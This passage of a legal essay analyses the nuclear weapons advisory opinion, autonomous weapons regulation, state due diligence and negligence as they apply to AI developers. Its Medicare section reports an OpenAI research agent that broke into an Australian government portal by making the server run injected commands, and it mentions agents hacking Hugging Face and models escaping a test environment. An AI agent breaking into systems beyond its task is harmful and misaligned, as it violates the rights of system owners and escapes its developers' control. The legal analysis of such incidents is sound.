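Both camps in the Lotus debate can cite the opinion in their support because two judges interpreted this gap in opposite ways. Gilbert Guillaume of France reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in an extreme case, states remain free to act, and that the court had therefore implicitly accepted nuclear deterrence. He applied the Lotus maxim at the end of the inquiry. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the President, whose casting vote had carried the finding, insisted that the court had merely recorded an uncertainty and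 that nobody should take it as opening the way to lawful use.

### The judges who voted against

All fourteen judges also wrote individual statements, which added 230 pages to the 37-page opinion, according to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The seven who opposed the evenly split finding disagreed with each other.

Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought the court's finding was too weak. Weeramantry considered nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance, and argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation the system belongs to. He thought the weapons' known effects made them illegal under existing principles, so no treaty had to name them. Koroma agreed with the finding except for the word "generally". He denied that the law had any gap, and objected that the court had in effect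 let states that might use nuclear weapons judge their own case.

Schwebel and Guillaume thought the court should have accepted some uses of nuclear weapons as lawful. Schwebel relied on fifty years of practice, in which governments had built and deployed the weapons and the rest of the world had tolerated this and partly endorsed it in treaties. He mocked his colleagues for finding, after months of work, that there was no law on the most serious question of the age.

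Others objected to how the court reached its conclusion. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argued that the court contradicted itself by promising the General Assembly an answer and then declaring that it had none. Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court never applied the rules of humanitarian law step by step to show how it got to "generally". Shigeru Oda thought the court should have refused the request.

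The judges were much closer on ordinary uses of nuclear weapons than the seven-to-seven vote suggests. IPPNW counts Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma with the majority, which gives ten to four in favour of general illegality. That count is partisan but defensible, and it may even understate the agreement. IPPNW lists Schwebel and Guillaume as opponents, but Schwebel called the conclusion about "general" illegality "not unreasonable", and Guillaume accepted that nuclear weapons of mass destruction could be lawful only in extreme cases.

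The court could not find a specific rule against nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons later wrote one, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans them outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The case against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a human approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. A drone whose operator picks every target from a screen doesn't count, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI at all. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN group of government experts on the subject, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without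 human intervention.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law applies to them as it does to any other weapon. In 2018, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that they fail both moral tests in the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Human Rights Watch's argument from humanity has two parts. The first is respect for human life, which means keeping killing to a minimum. People manage this through compassion, judgment and a deep reluctance to kill. A machine has no compassion, and Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program it in advance for every situation on a battlefield. The second part is respect for human dignity. Even a machine that protected civilians well could not appreciate the value of the life it was ending, and would reduce its targets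 to objects.

As evidence of the public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited opinion surveys, open letters from scientists and religious leaders, and the positions of governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 wanted a binding instrument of some kind.

Advances in AI may weaken the argument from humanity's point about judgment, but not its point about dignity. The point about judgment assumed that weapons would follow "pre-programmed algorithms", which do badly in unpredictable situations. Much of current AI instead learns its behaviour from data, and tests could in principle show whether it performs better or worse than a frightened young soldier. Human Rights Watch itself records the other side's claim that machines lack the fear and anger that lead soldiers to kill civilians. The point about dignity doesn't depend on performance, but it would also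 apply to landmines, which cannot appreciate the value of life either. States have regulated mines by treaty, and many have banned anti-personnel mines the same way.

### Does the clause itself ban anything?

A government that wants to keep its autonomous weapons can reply that the Martens Clause alone bans nothing. On the narrow view, the clause means only that a weapon isn't permitted just because no treaty bans it. On Cassese's view, it guides the interpretation of other rules. The clause would outlaw a weapon by itself only on the view that Rob attributes to Shahabuddeen, and the court's majority in 1996 did not use it that way. The court cited the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons, then assessed them under the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering.

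The evidence about public conscience has a similar weakness. In 1996 the court considered decades of General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons and still found no customary ban. The judges were examining custom and did not ask whether the votes expressed the public conscience, so the opinion does not rule out Human Rights Watch's argument. But it would be odd if votes too divided to create a customary ban could create the same ban as evidence of public conscience.

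Human Rights Watch also called for a treaty banning the weapons, concluding that the clause showed the need for new law that was "both specific and strong". This makes sense politically and has worked before. The organisation credits the clause with a part in the negotiations that led states to prohibit blinding lasers before any army used them. But calling for new law weakens the legal argument that the clause already prohibits autonomous weapons. If it did, they would be unlawful without a treaty, although a treaty would still be useful for clarity and enforcement.

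Kolb's version is more favorable to Human Rights Watch's argument. A weapon that breaks no other rule can still fail his test of humanity, and a state is then forbidden to use it. But the reason it fails must be specific to the weapon or to how an army uses it. It is unclear whether a general dislike of machines that kill would qualify, and no court has had to decide.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

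The 1977 protocol requires states to address these questions before they use a new weapon. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The review covers the protocol and any other rule of international law that binds the state, so it includes the rules on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering whether or not a treaty mentions the weapon.

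Article 36 applies before a weapon is used, but it is a weak control. The state developing the weapon conducts the review itself and does not have to publish the result or get outside approval. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. The duty also falls only on states, so Article 36 does not require a company to review a civilian AI model before releasing it.

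An official reviewing a rifle can fire it and measure what the bullet does. With an AI system, the reviewer has to predict how software will behave in places and weather that nobody tested. The ICRC contrasted a bullet's predictable path with autonomous weapons at the 2026 talks, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. If an update changes the software's behaviour after the review, a careful state would have to review the system again.

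Whether a reviewer must also apply the Martens Clause depends on what the clause means, which is disputed. Human Rights Watch quotes the ICRC as acknowledging in 2018 that lawyers were still debating whether the clause was a binding standard for weapons or an ethical guideline. A reviewer who treats it as a guideline could note the moral objections and still approve the weapon.

### The talks in Geneva

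Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts, from 2014 to 2016. Formal talks started in 2017. According to a United Nations (2025) document, states told the expert group in 2023 to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind it would be. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

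The treaty's review conference, held every five years, ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the plan.

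The conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations.

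The proposals have become more detailed since 2018, when Human Rights Watch rejected any regulation that would let fully autonomous weapons exist. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asks for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This may not be much of a change, since the earlier demand covered only weapons without meaningful human control, a narrower category than all autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

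The outcome gives neither side much legal support. The lack of a treaty doesn't make autonomous weapons lawful, because in 1996 the court refused to infer anything from what negotiators had left out. But the fact that 163 states have asked for a rule is some evidence that they don't think they have one yet. Activists say that armies in a few places have already used drones that strike targets independently, with only the general principles to guide whoever authorised the strikes.

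### A drone, a valley and a rocket launcher

Suppose an army gives a drone an AI targeting system. An operator marks an area on a map, sets a two-hour window and selects mobile rocket launchers as the target. The drone compares its camera images with learned patterns and fires an explosive missile at each match. An army lawyer has to decide whether the operator may launch the drone.

Before assessing proportionality, the lawyer must know whether the system can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Suppose that in trials it recognised 95 of every 100 launchers and mistook one in every 100 lorries for a launcher. If the marked area is a valley with two launchers and 400 civilian lorries, the system will flag about two launchers and four lorries, so two thirds of its targets will be civilian. In a desert with 20 launchers and ten lorries, it will flag about 19 launchers, and a lorry only about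 once in ten missions. The lawyer therefore needs to know the traffic in that area at that hour as well as the trial results. In the valley, the army would have to shrink the area, wait for the road to empty or make an operator confirm each target.

*Proportionality* applies to strikes that hit their intended target. Suppose the drone finds a real launcher next to a block of flats. The lawyer has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. To estimate the harm, the lawyer needs to know how many people are likely to be in the flats at that time, how far the blast would reach and what the walls would stop. An overhead camera can show how many people are in the street, but not how many are indoors.

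Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town brings a far greater military advantage than destroying one that has broken down. The advantage also depends on the army's plans, which the drone's camera can't see. The law doesn't specify how many expected deaths a given advantage can justify. Three might be acceptable for the launcher about to fire, and thirty would surely be too many for the broken one, but reasonable commanders will disagree about many of the cases in between.

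This is harder with an autonomous weapon because the operator has to judge harm and advantage at launch, up to two hours before a strike, without knowing which launcher the drone will find. One solution is to approve the mission only if even the worst possible strike would be proportionate. Another is to have a person check each strike, but the weapon is then no longer autonomous. Otherwise the system has to weigh harm against advantage itself, and the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments.

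The lorries that the system mistakes for launchers don't belong in this calculation, because destroying one brings no military advantage to set against the driver's death. The lawyer should ask instead whether the army did everything feasible to verify its targets.

The rule against *unnecessary suffering* protects the launcher's crew. To apply it, the lawyer needs to know what injuries the missile's warhead causes and whether another available warhead would destroy the launcher while injuring the crew less. The targeting software hardly matters, because the crew's wounds are the same whether a person or a program chose the target. An ordinary explosive warhead would probably pass, but one that wounded the crew with fragments that X-rays cannot detect would break a specific ban. If the drone attacks again as a wounded soldier crawls away, a different rule applies, which protects soldiers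 who can no longer fight. For that rule, the lawyer needs to know whether the system can recognise an injured or surrendering person.

Even if the mission passes all these tests, Kolb's lawyer would still ask whether it offends humanity. Human Rights Watch would say that it does, because nothing in the drone understands what it means to kill the crew. A defence ministry would reply that a missile fired by a person doesn't understand this either, and more trials would not settle the disagreement.

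## Harm across borders: the Trail Smelter award and the breach of an Australian health portal

The law of war binds armies, but private businesses also harm people in other countries, usually in peacetime. International law gives states a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm of this kind, a standard of care called *due diligence*. The duty grew out of a dispute in the 1920s and 1930s over smoke from a Canadian smelter. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. Australia could try to use the duty against the United States, but it would have trouble at almost every step.

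### Smoke over Washington State

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which heated ore to extract metal, stood in a gorge on the Columbia River about seven miles north of the American border. The wind generally carried its sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages crops and trees, down the valley into Washington State. Between 1924 and 1930 the smelter's sulphur emissions roughly doubled, to about 10,000 tons a month.

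A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes were causing damage, and paid several farmers. In 1928 residents formed an association whose members were not allowed to settle individually, and the payments stopped. By then the US government had taken the matter up with Canada. A joint commission of the two countries valued the damage done before 1932 at $350,000. The company installed equipment to capture sulphur, but the Americans said the damage continued.

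Under a convention the governments signed in 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and three arbitrators would decide whether the smelter had done more damage since and how it should operate in future. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains their two awards, from 1938 and 1941.

The arbitrators had no specific rule to apply, and they knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. In the *Lotus* case, the lack of a specific rule had favoured the state that wanted to act, but here it didn't. Many authorities accepted that a state must protect other states from harmful acts by people on its territory. Canada had not disputed this principle, but the arbitrators found it hard to decide how much harm would violate it.

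The arbitrators relied for this on the US Supreme Court, which had been deciding pollution disputes between American states for decades. The convention required them to apply American law as well as international law. Georgia had won a case against copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying its forests. Missouri had failed to stop Illinois from polluting a river, partly because Missouri did the same. From these cases the arbitrators concluded that a state may not use its land, or let anyone else use it, so that fumes injure another state or the people and property there. This applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

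After the tribunal's 1938 award, scientists spent more than two years measuring the gas in the valley with recorders, balloons and aeroplanes. The 1941 award then let the company keep smelting under permanent controls, provided that it caused no damage for which an American court would compensate a private landowner.

The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A moot-court memorandum from ILSA, a law students' association, records the objection that Canada had already accepted liability in the convention, so the tribunal didn't need to state a general rule. The arbitrators noted that Canada had assumed responsibility. But they also held that Canada had to keep the smelter's conduct within international law "apart from the undertakings in the Convention", so they at least thought the duty existed without the convention.

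### How the duty became general

In 1949 the International Court of Justice decided the *Corfu Channel* case, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that a state has a duty, not specific to pollution, not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

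The environmental branch of the duty developed separately. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained about a mill on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to another state's environment, and that it must both make rules and enforce them.

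The International Court of Justice relied on all these cases in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the duty covers greenhouse gases even though they come from every country and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The duty has four parts:

- *Foreseeable risk.* The duty begins before any harm occurs. The more likely or the more severe the possible harm, the more care a state must take.
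- *Significant harm.* Trivial harm is not enough, and whether harm is significant depends on the circumstances.
- *Capacity to act.* The court expects more of a state with money and expertise than of one without.
- *Reasonable measures.* A state must make and enforce rules for public and private operators, seek out the relevant science, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate.

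A state that does all this and still fails to prevent the harm has not broken its duty, which the court called an obligation of conduct rather than of result. The court also stressed that it was stating existing law and could not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". An advisory opinion on the climate therefore doesn't show that states owe each other the same care over computers.

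### The agent in the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had a web portal where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. OpenAI had given a research task about medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal without an account or password by making the server run commands sent through the public search interface.

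OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords.

The main dates, in Australian time, were:

- *19 June*, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: the agent entered the portal. It was still 18 June in California, which is the date most reports give.
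- *12 August* at the latest: OpenAI's security staff recorded the incident. They found it in a review of past runs that the company began after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July.
- *10 September*: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
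- *19 September*: the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

Australia's government thus heard of the intrusion 83 days after it happened, and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said it had wanted to understand the facts first, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI had since begun notifying victims immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November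 2025. He also supported a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

### Whether the breach was an act of the United States

International law holds a state responsible only for its own conduct. *Attribution* is the legal step that treats someone's act as the state's. A soldier's acts count as the state's, but a private company's acts usually don't. They do if the state directed or controlled them, gave the company government powers to exercise, or later adopted them as its own.

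None of this seems to apply to the Medicare breach. There is no sign that an American official ordered the research on medical spending or even knew about it. The answer would be different if the agent had been collecting data for an American intelligence agency.

Although the Trail tribunal held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", it described Canada's duty as seeing to it that the smelter behaved lawfully. On this reading, Canada was responsible for its own failure to control the company, and the smelting remained a private act. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* makes a similar distinction for military AI, between attributing conduct to a state and blaming the state for what it failed to do while a system was being developed.

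So Australia would have to complain about something the United States itself failed to do.

### Whether the United States owed Australia due diligence

The international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias make the fullest case, in *'Handle with Care'* (2024), that states must already exercise due diligence over AI, because the general duties of international law don't depend on the technology. They write in the abstract that international law applies to AI "by default". So for them, a general principle covers new technology unless someone shows otherwise, which is the opposite of permission by default.

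They rely mainly on two duties. In their view, the *Corfu Channel* duty binds a state that should have known what was happening on its territory, even if it did not know. The duty in the Trail Smelter award, which they call the *no-harm rule*, applies even when the activity causing the harm is lawful. In one of their examples of a possible breach, which is close to the Medicare case, a private entity uses AI to extract private data from another country.

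The no-harm rule is harder to apply to computers than Coco and Dias suggest. They point out that the rule was never purely environmental, since it has roots in disputes about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. But they acknowledge that the draft articles on the subject by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. That description easily covers sulphur dioxide but hardly covers a command that makes a server list its files.

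Kenny (2023) objects to the whole approach. He argues that due diligence is a standard of care inside particular rules, so a lawyer must first find a binding rule that covers the conduct. He finds none in cyberspace, because states at the United Nations have agreed only on a voluntary norm, and too few of them treat due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation for it to have become customary law. He regards scholars who say otherwise as proposing new law to fill gaps that worry them. The voluntary norm would not help Australia much either. Under it, states should not let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by computer, and a private company's accidental intrusion is not normally such an act.

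In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) had already described the law as a "patchwork" of separate duties, so, like Kenny, they don't claim that due diligence is a single rule covering everything. They disagree with Kenny about whether the old duties apply to computers without a new agreement between states. To argue that they do, Coco and de Souza Dias can cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have called due diligence in cyberspace an obligation as well as a principle. They can also cite the 1996 opinion, in which the court refused to exempt new weapons from old law.

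But in 1996 the nuclear powers had accepted that the old law applied to them, and in the 1930s Canada had accepted the general principle. States have reached no comparable agreement about cyberspace. Kenny seems to me more convincing on what states have accepted, and Coco and Dias on whether a technology's novelty should matter.

The United Nations human rights office has since taken a position closer to theirs. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the office's report to the Human Rights Council treats due diligence over AI as a duty of states, with roots in general international law. But CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes the report as dealing with states' duties to protect human rights, whereas Australia's complaint would be that somebody had broken into a government server.

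Even if the *Corfu Channel* duty applies, Australia would have to show that the United States knew or should have known about the danger. Coco and Dias argue that everyone knows AI behaves unpredictably outside the situations it was trained for, so a state can't plead ignorance. This seems too broad, since it would put every government with an AI company in its territory on notice of almost any accident. A specific warning is better evidence of knowledge. In June there was no public sign that OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems during tests, but after the Hugging Face breach in July there was.

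Australia would therefore have a stronger case over a later incident. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack the week before, within 48 hours. By then the American government would have struggled to call such an intrusion unforeseeable.

### What reasonable measures would have been

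A diligent government would not have to watch every test. The measures that the climate opinion and Coco and Dias describe are mostly ordinary regulation: risk assessments, independent audits, monitoring, mechanisms for stopping a system, and penalties for companies that ignore the rules. For agents like the one in June, American law could have required developers to do three things:

- restrict which outside systems an agent can send commands to during a test;
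- monitor its internet traffic as the test runs;
- report any intrusion to the government and the victim within a fixed time.

The Trail tribunal ordered something similar for a smelter. It had instruments placed along the valley to help control the emissions before crops failed.

The climate opinion expects states to use readily available technology against a known risk, with some allowance for cost. KBC reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for improper internet use. The company added this within months of the breach, so the technology must have been available or nearly so at the time. But a regulator might not have known in June to require it. Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI said its review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

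A reporting deadline would have been simpler. If American law had required companies to report an intrusion within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of on 10 September. But only monitoring would have helped shorten the 54 days before OpenAI's staff recorded the breach.

The United States could argue, borrowing from Missouri's lawsuit, that Australia could not easily complain about America's lack of a mandatory reporting law for AI incidents, because in October Australia had no such law either and was only considering one. That argument is not very strong, because OpenAI is an American company and the American government is much better placed to regulate it. Since the climate opinion ties the standard of care to a state's capacity, the United States may owe more care here than Australia would.

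### Whether the harm was serious enough

The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia rated the impact as low and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "relatively minor". The government had to take a website offline, set up a taskforce and begin a forensic investigation. That is some harm, but the case doesn't seem to be "of serious consequence" in the Trail tribunal's sense.

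Other tests set different thresholds. Coco and Dias report that the International Law Commission takes "significant" to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious, though the harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as health, property or industry. The breach would probably fail this test as well, although a lawyer could argue that the cost of the clean-up counts as such an effect. States have not agreed on any threshold for harm done through computers.

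The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable". He and Marles can both be right, because an intrusion can be wrong without doing much damage, as when someone breaks into an office and copies a price list. The *Corfu Channel* duty has no minimum level of harm, so it suits this kind of complaint better than the no-harm rule does. But it requires a violation of Australia's rights, and states disagree about whether a remote intrusion into a government computer violates sovereignty.

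Australia might also point out that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and that the climate opinion accepts that many small contributions can add up to significant harm. The comparison only partly works, because greenhouse gases collect in one atmosphere, whereas an intrusion in Brazil does not make Australia's injury any worse. The number of incidents does affect foreseeability. If agents get into systems where they don't belong this often, one of them may eventually reach a system that a hospital depends on, and a careful government would regulate before that happens. But on Coco and Dias's own account, a state breaks the no-harm rule only once the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim.

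### Who would decide

The Trail arbitrators had authority only because both governments gave it to them in 1935. No court has automatic jurisdiction over a dispute like the one about the health portal. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia could bring a case there only with American consent or under a treaty that already sends this kind of dispute to the court.

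Australia would also have trouble with the evidence. By the time of the Trail awards, both governments had installed gas recorders, and the arbitrators had years of readings from each side. In the Medicare case, the agency has its server logs, but the records of what the AI agent was doing and why belong to OpenAI.

Fifteen years passed between Stroh's complaint and the final award. Australia's government has so far used its own law instead. It is considering whether the breach violated existing law and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

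## Carelessness without a broken rule: The T.J. Hooper and AI developers

States owe the duty of due diligence to each other, so someone harmed by an AI company can't sue the company for breaching it. But they can sue for negligence under domestic law, even if no statute mentions what the company did. American lawyers often illustrate this with a dispute over two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm in 1928.

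### Two tugs without working radios

In March of that year the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on 8 March, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last refuge before New York. By noon the next day they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The rear barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after the tugs had rescued their crews.

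Four other tugs had left Virginia on the same afternoon with similar tows, and all four had sheltered behind the breakwater. The US government broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day, and the trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper* (Coxe, 1931) concluded that those reports had persuaded the other captains to stop. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard none of them. Each had brought his own radio, one of them home-made, but neither radio worked properly. Both admitted at the trial that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast.

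No statute required these tugs to carry a radio. The federal radio act applied to steamers with fifty or more people aboard and required equipment for calling for help rather than for receiving forecasts. The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to supply a receiver. Coxe answered that the standard for a properly equipped vessel doesn't depend on statutes and changes with knowledge and experience. The appeals court upheld his ruling in 1932, in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand that Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reproduces.

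The two judges disagreed about what other owners did. One witness had said that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had radios, and Coxe found the practice almost universal. Hand looked instead at whether owners supplied the radios, and he found no general custom because only one company did and the rest left the matter to their crews. He held this owner liable even though, by his count, it had done what nearly all its competitors did. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

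Hand's sentence, like the famous one in *Lotus*, goes further than the case required. He immediately added that the tug business had no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, so the court could side with the more careful owners. Two other facts made the ruling easier: receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug with heavy barges strung out over half a mile had no other way to learn of some dangers.

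The court found the tugs "unseaworthy", a term from maritime law, but later courts have cited the opinion in many kinds of negligence cases. Because the barges were in poor condition, the tugs' owner paid only half their value and shared liability for the coal.

### What an injured person must prove

Suppose a seller of herbal cures uses the model from the first section to talk a woman out of cancer treatment, and she dies. Her family sues the developer for negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the elements of such a claim, and the family must show that each is more likely true than not.

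- *Duty.* The developer must have owed the woman a duty of care. Courts usually assume a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, and most defendants don't dispute it. This one might, because people generally have no duty to stop somebody else from doing harm unless they made the danger worse.
- *Breach.* The developer must have done less than a reasonably prudent developer would have done. It can't plead ignorance of a common technique, but nobody expects it to use new research that few people have tried in practice.
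- *Causation.* The family must show that the woman would have continued her treatment if the developer had been careful. Her death must also be a foreseeable kind of result. The developer's own tests showed that the model could do this, so it would have trouble calling the death unforeseeable.
- *Damage.* Death clearly counts. If the woman had only suffered distress or lost money, many courts would dismiss the claim.

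None of this depends on SB 53. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into statute. While that bill was pending, Choi pointed out that courts could hear negligence claims without it.

Because negligence requires damage, nobody can sue over a risk alone. A driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a ticket, but he isn't liable for negligence. Likewise, the family has no claim on the day the developer releases the model, however reckless the release.

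### What common practice proves

The family would probably try to show that other developers test for this danger. Similar evidence mattered in *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case that Open Casebook also reproduces. A tenant was severely cut when the glass door of his bathtub shattered. The building's manager admitted that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed such doors had customarily used safety glass or plastic. Safety organisations had also warned against ordinary glass. The state's highest court held that a jury could find the landlord careless on this evidence. It reasoned that a common practice reflects the experience of many people and shows that a precaution is practical and that others could have learned of it.

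But the jury still had to decide whether the practice was reasonable. The court quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that the standard is "reasonable prudence". A landlord may therefore be careless despite following the custom, as the tugs' owner was, or may have a good reason for departing from it.

*Trimarco* also shows that a gap in a statute doesn't rule out liability. New York had required safety glass since 1973, but only in new installations. The landlord's door was older, yet he could still be liable. The court nevertheless ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury hear about the statute, which was unfair to a landlord it did not bind.

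If a Californian court took the same view, the developer could not defend itself by pointing out that SB 53's list of dangers omits persuasion, and the family could not cite SB 53 to the jury as the standard for persuasion.

### Putting numbers on care

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand mentioned that a radio cost little and protected the barges well, but he gave no figures. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, read the decision as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the value of the lost cargo. Hand made the comparison explicit in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about an unattended barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. He used three quantities: the cost of a precaution (*B*), the probability of harm without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). A person who omits the precaution is careless if

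*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a developer could run a safety test before release for $2 million, including the cost of the delay. The test is for a danger that would cause $1 billion of harm. For simplicity, assume that the test would certainly reveal the danger and that the developer would then fix it at no further cost.

| Probability of harm without the test | Expected harm (*P* × *L*) | Cost of the test (*B*) | Is it careless to skip the test? |
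|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 1 in 500 | $2 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $2 million | No |

The test and the possible harm are the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on whether the probability is above or below 1 in 500, and possibly nobody knows which it is. The tug captains' generation had long experience of March gales on that coast, but there is no comparable record for a new model. The family's expert might say 1 in 100 and the developer's expert 1 in a million, and the jury would have little to check either figure against.

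The result also depends on how the jurors handle the disagreement. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the family's expert is right and a 70 per cent chance that the developer's is. If they average the two estimates using those weights, the probability is about 3 in 1,000 and the expected harm about $3 million, so the developer was careless. If they ask only which expert is more likely to be right, the developer wins. The family has the burden of proof, which probably favours the second approach. So even under a general duty of care, a developer can have something close to permission by default when a danger may be real but nobody can measure it.

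The family might do better to argue that the developer was careless not to find out. A rough preliminary check costing $20,000 would be worth running if the probability of harm were above 1 in 50,000, assuming it would catch every dangerous model. If it would catch only one in ten, it would be worth a tenth as much, and the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 5,000.

### Why negligence may suit frontier models

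Most legal scholars who have written about AI want something stricter than negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan disagrees. He observes that many of the stricter proposals predate today's general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. A frontier model can teach programming, discuss a diagnosis or run errands online, and its developer can cause harm in as many ways. He therefore wants to build on the law's most general duty, the duty to take reasonable care.

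The obvious alternative is *products liability*, a set of rules that can make businesses pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. These rules were made for goods that are sold, and Ramakrishnan's best argument is that a developer can do serious damage without selling anything.

Internal use is the clearest example. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable under existing law for careless containment. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

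A developer can also be careless with a model's weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model, perhaps without its safeguards. The developer has sold nothing to the thief, but a jury could still ask whether better security would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented.

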